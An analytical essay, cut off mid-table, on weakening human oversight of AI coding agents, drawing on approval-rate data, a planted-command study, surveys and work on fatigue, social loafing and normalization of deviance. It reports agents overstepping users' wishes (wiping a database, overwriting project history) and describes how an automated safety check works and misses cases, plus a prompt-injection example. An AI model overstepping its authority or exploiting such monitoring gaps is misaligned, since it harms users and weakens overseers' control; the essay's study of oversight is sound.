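In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. In August, Anthropic reported 97%. Users may have become less careful between the two reports, but the mix of users and tasks may also have changed. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) gives a similar approval rate, 97.1%, for one week's use of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent.

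A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the prompts. If one prompt in 200 is dangerous, someone who judges every prompt perfectly will approve 99.5% of them. Automated checks block actions about as rarely as people do. Cursor reports that the check in its code editor blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews, while Kiro's blocks under 1% and refers about 2% to the user.

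Likewise, the 39% rejection rate for plans doesn't prove that people read them more closely. A plan for a new feature gives the reader more to disagree with than a request to list some files, and rejecting it is a normal way to ask for a different design.

The steps people take to avoid prompts are easier to interpret. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets it run certain shell commands without asking, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules were very broad. A rule that lets Claude Code run any Python program, for example, in practice lets it do almost anything. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began in bypass mode, which skips nearly every check. In Kiro, 13.4% of sessions began with the equivalent setting.

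*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links such habits to accidents. A weakness in user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported cases of agents mishandling files. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain anything, so even an alert person can't judge the request without opening it.

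### The planted command

To find out whether people read prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them a coding project made for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Even if the tester approved it, nothing dangerous ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured.

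Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The automated check in Anthropic's auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

| | Automated check blocked the command | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding a human tester to the automated check would have stopped only six more commands, for a total of 943. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the check blocked and 5% of those it allowed, so the commands that got past the check seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

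Testers also refused dangerous commands less often as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention after approving so many prompts. It also fits learning, since fifty harmless prompts are some evidence that the next one will be harmless. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared, so the testers who saw 50 or more prompts may also have differed from the rest.

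Whatever caused the decline explains only a small part of the failure. About five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session, before they had much reason to be tired.

The study's artificial setup could have biased the result in either direction. Testers may have been less careful than usual because none of their own code was at risk, or more careful because they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic was also reporting on its own product, in an article announcing that auto mode would become the default. Clearly dangerous commands may also be the kind that an automated check handles best.

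Anthropic didn't vary what testers knew about other people's behaviour, so the study can't show how much peers matter. It does suggest that people will approve dangerous commands in large numbers even without colleagues setting a bad example.

An experiment unconnected to Anthropic's study points the same way. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a researcher named Yan asked 113 people to supervise a simulated day of an agent's work. When the agent overstepped its authority, it was mostly because a person had explicitly approved the action. Rules that participants wrote in advance stopped fewer of these actions than case-by-case approval or an automated reviewer did.

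### Experience and interruptions

In a February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Anthropic suggests that trust builds steadily as people use the tool. But the comparison covers only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the following February averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have disliked approval prompts from the start.

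Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it for around ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. The Decoder calls the increase slight, although the rate nearly doubled.

Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a change of strategy. New users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. It also acknowledges other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more correction, and Claude Code's default settings at the time pushed new users towards approving each action.

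An interruption is better evidence of attention than an approval, because a user has to notice something before stopping the agent. But even experienced users leave about 91% of turns uninterrupted, and Anthropic can't tell whether anyone was watching those turns.

People also tend to interrupt agents for reasons other than danger. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Asked why they intervened, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 51% said it had changed more than they asked. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Interruptions may therefore do more to steer the work than to prevent harm.

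Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily review its actions carefully. In the same survey, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference small enough to be chance. Developers who gave agents more autonomy didn't compensate with other safeguards either. These percentages may not hold for developers in general, because the respondents were volunteers and only 203 of 583 submissions remained after the researchers screened out careless, duplicate and automated ones.

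People may also be checking finished code less. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents on GitHub during the first seven months of 2025. Between each person's earlier and later reviews, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments on particular lines of code fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of their reviews. Over the same period, reviewers in these projects became less likely to approve code written by people, so they weren't simply becoming more lenient.

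Yu and colleagues think habit and a growing workload explain this better than justified trust. But they acknowledge they can't rule out that the agents' code improved, which would leave reviewers fewer faults to find and lead them to approve more and comment less. All four agents they compared received updates during 2025, and the researchers had no measure of code quality.

Fewer interventions can also accompany better work by the agent. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

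Some reduction in checking is probably unavoidable as people run more agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even non-technical employees there would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

### The argument that agents wear out their overseers

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the design of current agents makes poor oversight likely. Users have to do their own work while supervising the agent, which produces plans, commands and explanations faster than they can read them. They therefore rely on quick judgements and approve whatever looks normal.

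According to Mitchell and colleagues, the damage then builds up because "oversight degrades the overseer". People lose the skill to judge a task they seldom do themselves, and they lose track of what the agent is doing if they seldom intervene. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because a more capable machine leaves its operator less prepared for the rare occasion when the machine fails.

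They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may use people's approvals to train later versions of an agent. If tired users approve any explanation that reads smoothly, training will reward smooth explanations, and the next version will be even harder to supervise.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. The planted-command study supports the claim about fatigue, at least within a single session. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 63% of developers found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding, although 83% said agents reduced their workload. The claim about lost skills depends more on studies of other tools and tasks, such as writing essays with a chatbot. Mitchell and colleagues present the feedback loop as a risk but do not measure it in a deployed agent.

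Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks permission to take actions while a longer plan is under way. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adapt.

### Can an automated check take over?

A stronger reply to Mitchell and colleagues is that tired people may not need to review every command. In the planted-command study, Anthropic's check blocked 89% of commands that people mostly approved, and it did not get worse as sessions went on.

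The check has two stages. A fast filter looks at each action that Claude Code's standing rules don't already allow, and errs on the side of blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model reasons more carefully about whether the user authorised it. The model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to approve something.

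Tests on real actions gave a similar but less favourable result. In its March post, Anthropic reports that the check missed 17% of 52 cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, someone who says "clean up the PR" hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. The 52 cases included actions that Anthropic employees had refused at the time, so attentive people do sometimes stop an agent. Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

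Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. In 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, the agent took a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. This comparison is weaker than the planted-command study because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm. It also leaves out unflagged sessions, so auto mode would look safer than it is if the safety system flagged more harmless sessions in that mode.

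So whether giving up prompts makes work less safe depends on what replaces them. Out of 1,000 commands like those in the study, the testers would have stopped about 136, the automated check about 890, and bypass mode almost none. The number of prompts people answer would fall in both auto mode and bypass mode, although auto mode is probably safer than prompts and bypass mode is not.

Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but wants more independent evidence that it can resist attacks. He gives the example of a software package with instructions for the agent to download some files before running the tests. The download command looks ordinary, but it runs a second package that steals data. He can't see how any version of auto mode could prevent this.

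### What is lost when people stop looking

Automated checks, like permission prompts for individual actions, can let through every step of a plan that solves the wrong problem. Wu and colleagues' respondents intervened mostly because of such misunderstandings. A person who has stopped watching will find them late or not at all.

People may also lose influence over choices that have no single right answer. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the common assumption that experts who use agents still make the decisions that matter. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* by having 50 professional analysts use Claude Code to analyse data and recommend a policy. At each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour.

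The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if its preference had no effect. When asked afterwards to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. None of the options was wrong, so an automated check would have had nothing to block. But someone who later read the analysts' reasons would have thought the analysts had used their own judgement, when a coin flip had mostly decided the outcome. The analysts were actively working on the problem, so taking part doesn't guarantee that people will contribute their own view.

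Auto mode still needs people at difficult moments. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. By then the user may have spent hours on something else and have little idea why the agent is stuck, which is the situation that worried Bainbridge. But a prompt that appears only after repeated blocks may get more attention than the fiftieth routine one. The planted-command study doesn't test this, because its testers saw a steady stream of prompts.

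### Surveys that point in opposite directions

Surveys of companies give conflicting impressions of whether oversight is weakening. According to surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat, companies became more cautious between July and August 2026 (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). In a survey by the research firm Vanson Bourne, managers said that much of their AI already runs without routine review (Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*).

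| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plumb | VentureBeat readers and panel members whose organisations use autonomous agents; 140 people answered in August, about 118 of them from such organisations | They let some changes to live systems go ahead on automated tests alone, or plan to within a year | 75% in July, 56% in August |
| Plumb | The same | They expect to keep human approval for the foreseeable future | 20% in July, 42% in August |
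| Pogorelec | 3,600 decision-makers at companies with over $500 million in revenue | Their AI acts without routine review or human approval | 54% to 59%, depending on the type of AI |
| Pogorelec | The same | They believe their people use AI output without checking it | 45% |

Much of the fall from 75% to 56% could reflect revised plans, because only 32% of the August respondents from organisations with agents already allowed such changes, while another 24% were working towards it. With about 118 people, chance could also move the August figure by around nine percentage points either way. The two surveys had separate, self-selected respondents, and more of those in August made the final decisions on buying AI. Plumb notes that the share fell among these decision-makers too, from 88% to 61%, so their greater number doesn't explain the whole change.

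The larger survey can't show a trend because it gives figures for only one point in time. It also covers some technology that isn't new, such as software that automates routine office processes, which companies often install so that nobody has to approve each step. And as Pogorelec points out, the managers reported what they believed their teams' systems did.

Both results could be accurate. A company might require human approval before an agent changes a live system, while its employees use AI-written reports without reading them closely. Surveys like these are weak evidence of what people do, especially when the organisations behind them sell research or advice on AI. They are better evidence that managers are uneasy. In Pogorelec's survey, 87% wanted a better way to approve, monitor and control the use of AI.

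### Which causes can the data separate?

The evidence is clearest for fatigue. The planted-command study took place within single sessions, so neither months of experience with the agent nor a change in the product's default settings can explain the drop from 17% to 5%. But the study can't separate tiredness from a growing belief that prompts are harmless. Salerno and colleagues warn designers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because a person may be approving out of habit or exhaustion.

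The effect of experience is harder to isolate. Someone who has used Claude Code for five months has had time to learn what it does well, to get tired of permission prompts, and to see what colleagues do. The agent has also changed in that time. Anthropic's comparison of new and experienced users does not separate these influences.

Default settings can change people's behaviour without changing their trust. Until August 2026, new users of Claude Code saw permission prompts unless they chose otherwise. On August 14, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, while business customers on Enterprise plans still had to choose it. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists auto mode as the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and in VS Code, a code editor. A rise in the use of auto mode after August would therefore be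 weak evidence that people trust the agent more. If use jumped on the team plans but not on the Enterprise plans, the default would be the likely reason. The figures on approvals and settings that Anthropic published in August predate the change.

Defaults can also make a practice look like the choice of many individuals. Anthropic has made auto mode the default for its own staff, so many of them may never have chosen it. Yet when employees told Willison that almost everyone there used it, their report sounded like the considered judgement of hundreds of experts. A newcomer to a team could easily mistake a default for its members' choice in the same way.

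The evidence on peers is the thinnest. Murphy-Hill et al. found that engineers were more likely to try an agent when their colleagues used it, but didn't measure how closely the engineers supervised it. Practitioners in Salerno et al.'s study (18 interviews and 115 survey responses) said that how closely they checked agents depended on things like trust, the importance of the task and time pressure. Colleagues could affect trust and time pressure, but the study didn't test that.

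Wu and colleagues asked developers whether they felt pressure to keep up with others. Those who found supervision more demanding, or ran into more problems with agents, tended to report more of this pressure. The pressure could lead people to check less, or people who are struggling with an agent could be more aware of falling behind. The survey found that how much autonomy developers gave their agents depended far more on the developer (28% of the variation) than on the type of work (2%). If teams set the norm, developers on the same team should give their agents similar autonomy, but the researchers didn't record who worked with whom.

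## How can following others lead to delegation before reliability is known?

A developer who copies colleagues and stops checking an agent may be right to do so, if the agent fails rarely enough. But everyone may assume that somebody else has confirmed this when nobody has. The team also finds fewer failures when fewer people check, so the agent's record seems to improve, and newcomers see a popular agent with no known accidents.

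None of the studies described so far followed this whole sequence among users of AI agents, but some of its links have evidence behind them:

- Other people's use makes an unfamiliar tool more attractive. Experiments with maze helpers and share forecasts support this, and the pattern among Microsoft's engineers is consistent with it.
- People read too much into a long run of similar choices. The urn experiments support this fairly well.
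- People who trust an agent more check it less. The study of AI-supported fact-checking offers only weak support for this.
- People check less when someone else is checking too. Experiments with simulated control rooms show this, but not for AI agents.
- A group that gets away with a shortcut comes to regard it as normal. The best evidence is a historical study of the space shuttle.

### When is supervision worth its cost?

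Supervision takes time, so a user whose agent fails rarely enough does better without it. Let f be the chance that the agent fails on a task, L the loss from a failure that nobody catches, d the share of failures that supervision catches in time, and k the cost of supervising one task. Without supervision, the expected loss per task is fL. With supervision, the user pays k and still loses f(1 − d)L on the failures that slip through. Dropping supervision therefore pays when

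fL < k + f(1 − d)L, which simplifies to f < k / (dL).

As an invented example, suppose that supervising a task takes one minute and catches half the failures, and that an uncaught failure wastes 1,000 minutes, or about two working days. The failure rate above which supervision saves time is then 1 / (0.5 × 1,000) = 0.2%, or one failure in 500 tasks. Suppose also that good agents fail on 0.1% of tasks and bad ones on 2%. Only a bad agent needs supervision, but the developer doesn't know which kind the team is using.

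| What the developer goes by | Chance that the agent is good | Expected failure rate | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 1.05% | Supervise |
| A cascade, read correctly | 84.5% | 0.39% | Supervise |
| The cascade and one passed test of their own | 92.7% | 0.24% | Supervise |
| Popularity, taken as proof | 100% | 0.10% | Stop |

The developer should stop supervising the agent only when at least 94.7% sure that it is good. In the earlier cascade example, any confidence over 50% justified adopting it. The crowd's behavior can therefore be enough reason to use an agent but not enough to leave it unsupervised.

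From 84.5%, the developer needs only about ten percentage points of overconfidence to cross the threshold. In the experiment by Grebe and colleagues, three uninformative guesses raised some people's confidence by 26 points.

Colleagues who have stopped supervising the agent can mislead a newcomer even more than colleagues who merely use it. If they followed the rule above, they would stop only after strong evidence. With tests that are right 70% of the time, passes would have to outnumber failures by four. A newcomer who assumes that colleagues reason this way will infer that each of them tested the agent a lot. But they may have stopped because of approval fatigue, pressure from their employer or a change in the default settings, none of which is evidence that the agent is reliable.

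The rule sometimes favours less supervision. If a failure wastes 100 minutes instead of 1,000, the limit rises to 2%, and supervising even a bad agent gains nothing. Poor supervision is also less worth keeping, because someone who approves prompts without reading them gives up little by turning them off. If d were only 0.136, the testers' refusal rate in Anthropic's planted-command study, the limit would be about 0.74%, and the developer who correctly expects a failure rate of 0.39% should stop supervising.

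### How many tasks does it take to be sure?

A developer who wants to judge an agent by its record instead of guessing faces a problem that surgeons also faced in the 1990s. A record without failures doesn't show that the risk is zero. Endoscopic surgery was booming, and some surgeons claimed to have had no deaths or complications. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded them that if something hasn't happened in n cases, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n.

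The formula is based on how likely a run of successes is to happen by luck. If every task carries the same risk, an agent with failure rate f has a probability of (1 − f)ⁿ of completing n tasks without a failure. When f is 0.2%, this probability falls to 5% at n = 1,497. A developer therefore needs to see about 1,500 tasks without a failure to be 95% confident that the agent's failure rate is below 0.2%.

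At ten tasks a day, completing 1,500 tasks takes 150 working days. By then the vendor may well have replaced the model, in which case the count should start again.

Even an agent that fails on only 0.1% of tasks would probably not pass this test, since it has a 22% chance of completing 1,500 in a row without a failure. After one failure, the developer would need a total of about 2,400 tasks to draw the same conclusion. These figures assume that the developer notices every failure. A developer who notices only half would need to see no failures in about 3,000 tasks instead of 1,500.

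A developer who already knew a lot about agents could decide much sooner. Suppose the developer knows that every agent fails on either 0.1% or 2% of tasks, and is 84.5% sure that this one is the 0.1% kind. If the developer notices half of all failures, 126 tasks without a noticed failure are enough to raise that confidence to 94.7%. But nobody knows that agents have only two possible failure rates. An agent that fails on 0.5% of tasks, well over the limit, has a 73% chance of getting through 126 tasks without a failure that this developer would notice.

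Developers can also pool their results. Seven of them would need only about 215 tasks each to reach 1,500, provided that they give the agent similar work, look for failures and share what they find. An agent with a million users could complete that many tasks in minutes. Its popularity would be excellent evidence of reliability if all those users checked its work and reported what they found, but each of them has a reason to leave that to the others.

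### Leaving the checks to somebody else

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) introduced the game of that name, which economists and sociologists use to study this temptation. Everyone in a group benefits if at least one member makes a sacrifice, and everyone loses if nobody does. Suppose several people plan to install the same add-on for their agents. If one of them read its instructions carefully, they would all learn of any danger, but each would rather somebody else did the reading.

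Let b be the benefit to each person if somebody checks, c the cost of checking, n the number of people and p the chance that any one of them checks. If they all choose in the same way without talking to each other, p settles where checking and not checking are equally attractive:

b − c = b × [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹]

The left side is what a person gets by checking. The right side is the benefit multiplied by the chance that at least one of the others checks. Solving for p gives the formula in Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*:

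p = 1 − (c/b)^(1/(n − 1))

The chance that nobody checks is (c/b)^(n/(n − 1)). The table shows an illustration in which checking costs a tenth of its benefit.

| Number of users | Chance that each one checks | Chance that nobody checks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1% |
| 7 | 32% | 6.8% |
| 10 | 23% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 2% | 9.8% |

So in theory, an add-on with 100 users is about ten times as likely to go unchecked as one with two. The free-riding doesn't make anyone better off, since each person's expected gain is b − c, which they could get by always checking. A group can solve the problem by agreeing on who will check, since one check is enough, but strangers who download the same add-on rarely discuss it.

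People volunteer more often than the formula predicts. Kopányi-Peuker had 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia play the game once, in groups of 3, 15, 39 or about 100. Everyone in a group received €10 if at least one member volunteered, and volunteering cost €5 or €8. The formula predicts that about half of the groups of 15 would have no volunteer at the lower cost, and nearly 80% at the higher one, but all 16 groups of 15 or more had at least one. Among the groups of three, 33% had no volunteer at the lower cost and 59% had none at the higher.

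One reason may be that some people like to be the one who helps. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, let participants give up $1 or $4 to help a group member who had missed out on a $10 bonus. Between 15% and 36% volunteered at the first possible moment, depending on the cost and on whether the others would learn who had paid. If 22% of developers liked being the one to check agents, a team of seven would have an 18% chance of having none, while a community of 100 would almost certainly have several.

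Large communities may therefore be better than small teams at finding an agent's faults, contrary to the formula. But Bergstrom and colleagues add that such volunteers may not be enough when a job needs many people. Checking an AI agent is often that kind of job, because a new version or a new kind of task needs another check. In these games, one volunteer also secures the whole benefit for everyone, but a person who reads an agent's work may miss the fault or not report it.

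### What happens when two people watch the same machine?

A development team that reviews an agent's work together is more like the crew of a control room. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016), 36 people, nearly all students, ran a simulated chemical plant. An automated system diagnosed the state of each reaction chamber and proposed what to do. Participants could check each diagnosis by opening the two readings behind it, but they also had two other tasks. Some worked alone, while others believed that a partner at the next workstation was checking the same diagnoses and that only the team's result counted.

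People working alone fully checked 112.3 of the 144 diagnoses on average, while people with a partner checked 84.6. Together, two partners covered 125.0, not significantly more than one person working alone. If both had worked independently and as hard as people working alone, they would have covered about 137. Over the 48 minutes, people with a partner began to check slightly less, while people working alone began to check slightly more.

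That experiment couldn't show whether pairs missed more failures, because the automated system never made a mistake. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two later experiments in which Cymek tested this. People who shared the monitoring found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and two partners' combined results were no better than one person's. When partners expected feedback on their own performance, they checked about as much as people working alone, and pairs found more failures than individuals.

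Psychologists call this drop in effort social loafing. It differs from the mistake in an information cascade because a person who loafs may judge the machine accurately but expect the partner to catch its errors. Correcting that person's trust in the machine would not restore the missing checks.

People may also loaf when their partner is a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch asked 42 students to find defects in 320 pictures of circuit boards. Some students worked alone, and others received pictures on which a robot had supposedly marked the defects. The marks were right for the first three-quarters of the session, but in the last quarter the robot missed five defects. Students who worked after the robot found 3.30 of these on average, compared with 4.23 for students who worked alone.

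Both groups spent about the same time on each board and uncovered about the same area of it. They also said they tried hard and felt responsible for the task. The students who followed the robot therefore seem to have looked at the missed defects without noticing them. A team lead who measured only how long developers spend on code review would miss this kind of lapse.

This result is tentative. The published p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06. The students may also have relaxed because the robot had just marked 72 defects without an error, rather than because they had a partner.

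None of these experiments used AI agents, but a developer using auto mode is in much the same position as the students with the robot, because a second AI model has already let each action through. A developer who reviews code after a careful colleague is in a similar position. *Lean back or lean in?* describes an earlier experiment in which two people checked the quality of chemical products, one after the other. When the first person made almost no errors, the second checked less and less, and missed more of the remaining defects than people who worked alone.

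### How does a shortcut become normal?

Once people check an agent less, they have to judge it by whether anything visibly goes wrong. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how this can mislead a whole organisation. Her term "normalization of deviance" describes how departures from a safety standard come to seem acceptable after repeatedly causing no visible harm.

Vaughan developed the idea from the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven. Hot gas had been eroding the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets for years, and NASA engineers knew it. Vaughan explains in *System Effects* why they didn't see this as a reason to stop flying. A flight with damage was often followed by one with less, so the engineers believed they had fixed the problem. They didn't expect damage that happened in unusual circumstances to recur, and damage that became common looked like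 part of normal operation.

Each safe return strengthened the belief that the shuttle could tolerate the damage. Before the Challenger disaster, the shuttle had flown safely 24 times. By the reasoning that Eypasch and colleagues recommended to surgeons, 24 successes can't rule out a failure rate of nearly 12%.

NASA had a four-tier review before each flight that was meant to question such judgements adversarially. But senior reviewers depended on the project's own engineers for information and analysis, so each tier mostly approved the conclusion from the tier below. The four tiers therefore gave NASA far less than four independent opinions, much as the choices of a thousand adopters in a cascade rest on only two tests.

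Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that Vaughan found from the records that NASA had consistently followed its decision procedures, although she had expected to find managers breaking rules. The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that built the boosters warned against flying below 53°F, but they lacked the data to persuade NASA's managers. The temperature at liftoff was 36°F. Seventeen years later, NASA lost the shuttle Columbia after a similar history with falling foam.

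The comparison with AI agents has limits. NASA's engineers drew their confidence mainly from their own flights, not from watching another space agency. Vaughan also chose a case that ended in disaster. Many organisations must have been right to relax a safety rule after nothing went wrong, but few people study those cases.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in December 2025. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, an essay on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes organisations that let an agent take consequential actions, see that it usually goes well, and then reduce or abandon human oversight because "it worked last time". Temporary shortcuts become the new baseline, and people forget why they had safeguards. Copying colleagues would probably speed this up, since a newcomer who learns the shortcut from them never sees the old standard or the earlier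 near misses.

Rehberger is especially worried about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for the agent in a web page or file that it reads. A clean record is weak evidence that an agent is safe from such attacks. The 1,500-task calculation assumes that the risk stays constant, but an attacker can wait until an agent is popular enough to be worth attacking.

A documented accident caused by people copying each other would make the argument much stronger. Rehberger's examples include agents that formatted hard drives and wiped a company's live database, but he doesn't trace any of them to imitation. In a post from the same month, also called *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Willison (2025) noted that there had been no headline-grabbing case of prompt injection doing real economic harm.

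The reports of agents mishandling files and the malicious add-ons on ClawHub come closer, but neither demonstrates that copying other people led to harm.

### How can one or two people tip a team?

Whether unsupervised use spreads through a team may depend on very few of its members. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, gave each person in a crowd a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person joins in. If 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 starts, the person with threshold 1 follows, and eventually all 100 take part. If the person with threshold 1 has a threshold of 2 instead, only the first person takes part.

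The same thing could happen in a team of seven with thresholds from 0 to 6. One developer who likes to work without prompts could lead the others, one by one, to stop supervising the agent, while an almost identical team kept supervising. Granovetter warns that a group's behaviour can be a poor guide to what its members think, although an onlooker would probably conclude that the first team had much more faith in the agent. Thresholds can also differ for reasons unrelated to evidence, such as how much each person minds being slow.

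Real teams are probably less sensitive to small differences than this. In Macy and Evtushenko's (2020) model, described in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, people act slightly at random and can change their minds, and small differences between groups matter much less. A developer might turn off prompts for one busy afternoon before anyone else does, and so start the sequence even if nobody in the team has a threshold of 0 or 1. The process can also reverse, when a few people resume supervision and others follow. Macy and Evtushenko note that Granovetter's article included no empirical tests, and none of the studies of AI agents described so far measured thresholds for giving up supervision.

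### Is the worry exaggerated?

Agents are improving, so trust that the evidence doesn't support today may be justified in a few months. If bad agents failed on 0.5% of tasks instead of 2%, a developer who was 84.5% sure that their agent was good would expect a failure rate of 0.16%. That is below the 0.2% limit, so the developer could stop supervising. Improvements like this may explain why Anthropic's staff began to intervene less in late 2025.

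However, Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability had improved much more slowly than accuracy. People may also give a better agent riskier work. If the loss from a failure rose from 1,000 to 3,000 minutes, the limit would fall to about 0.07%, and even a good agent would need supervision.

Another objection is that early users find faults. Security researchers exposed the weaknesses in ClawHub within months of OpenClaw's release, and the volunteering experiments suggest that a large community will nearly always include someone willing to look. This is a good reason to worry less about faults that affect everyone in the same way, such as a security hole in a popular add-on. It is less reassuring when faults depend on a team's own files and settings, because outsiders can't check these files and settings. The experiments with small groups and shared monitoring suggest that the team may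 not check them either.

Delaying delegation to a good agent also wastes time. In the supervision example, a minute spent supervising a good agent prevents only half a minute of expected losses, so over 1,500 tasks the developer wastes 750 minutes, or about a day and a half of work. With a bad agent, the developer loses nine minutes more on each unsupervised task than on a supervised one, so stopping supervision too early would waste the same 750 minutes in 83 tasks.

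These calculations assume that supervising a task takes one minute, which may be far too low. If it took five minutes, the limit would rise to 1%, and a developer who was 84.5% sure of the agent would be right to stop supervising it. Murphy-Hill and colleagues didn't measure how much of the early users' extra output came from supervising less.

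## How do workplace norms, blame and competition add to the pressure to delegate?

A developer may correctly judge that an agent still needs supervision and stop supervising it anyway. The calculations about failure rates don't account for the team lead's expectations, the annual review or who gets blamed when something goes wrong. These can push people to use an agent, and perhaps to leave it unsupervised, without changing their beliefs about its reliability.

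### Regret and the unusual choice

People tend to regret a bad outcome more when it follows from an unusual choice. If two drivers pick up hitchhikers and both get robbed, most people expect the driver who never normally stops to feel worse. In 1986 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller suggested that this is because people find it easier to imagine having done the usual thing. Someone who foresees the regret may stick to the usual option even when it is worse. For example, elite goalkeepers dive to one side at penalty kicks even when this isn't the best choice, because diving is the norm.

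*Three Essays on Norms* (Bogard, 2022) reports five experiments, run with Suzanne Shu, that apply this idea to algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject algorithms, especially after seeing them make mistakes. Bogard and Shu suspected that earlier studies had mostly used tasks people normally do themselves, so participants who rejected the algorithm might just have been rejecting the unusual choice.

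In the first experiment, 1,168 people read about Smith, a patient who chose whether a doctor or an algorithm would analyse a blood sample. The analysis missed a disorder, and participants rated from 0 to 6 how much Smith would regret the choice. When doctors usually did this work, participants expected Smith to regret choosing the algorithm 1.72 points more than choosing the doctor. When an algorithm usually did it, they expected Smith to regret choosing the algorithm 0.55 points less than choosing the doctor. On average, choosing the unusual method added 1.14 points to expected regret, and choosing the algorithm added 0.58.

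Another experiment tested whether norms also affect choices about money. All 911 participants saw the same forecasts for ten baseball players, but some were told the forecasts came from a talent scout and others that they came from an algorithm. Participants then read that teams usually rely on either scouts or algorithms, and chose which of the two to tie a small bonus to. The odds of abandoning the method they had seen were about 6.6 times as high if they had read that teams usually used the other one.

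These results don't fully separate regret from learning. In the blood-test story, participants read that the usual method was 99% accurate but were given no accuracy figure for the alternative, so Smith may have seemed to give up a proven method for an unknown one. In the baseball experiment, participants saw only one method's forecasts and could infer that teams preferred the other method for a good reason.

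Bogard and Shu recognised that a norm might signal accuracy, so they measured people's beliefs about the norm instead of announcing one. They had 390 people read about two travellers who missed their flights, one after following a cab driver's advice and the other after following Google Maps. Those who thought it more normal to navigate by Google Maps were more willing to use it themselves. But people who think an app is good may also assume that it is widely used, so this experiment doesn't separate the effect of the norm from that of perceived accuracy either.

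### When colleagues already use AI

In *Would I regret being different?*, Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025) asked 245 people in Britain to imagine being a newly hired analyst at a consulting firm who has to write a market report and can ask either a senior analyst or an AI tool such as ChatGPT for help. The newcomer sees which option colleagues use or, in some versions, which one the boss uses. Participants were then told which option the newcomer chose and that the client disliked the report, and they rated the newcomer's regret on a five-point scale.

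| | Others usually ask the senior analyst | Others usually use AI |
|---|---|---|
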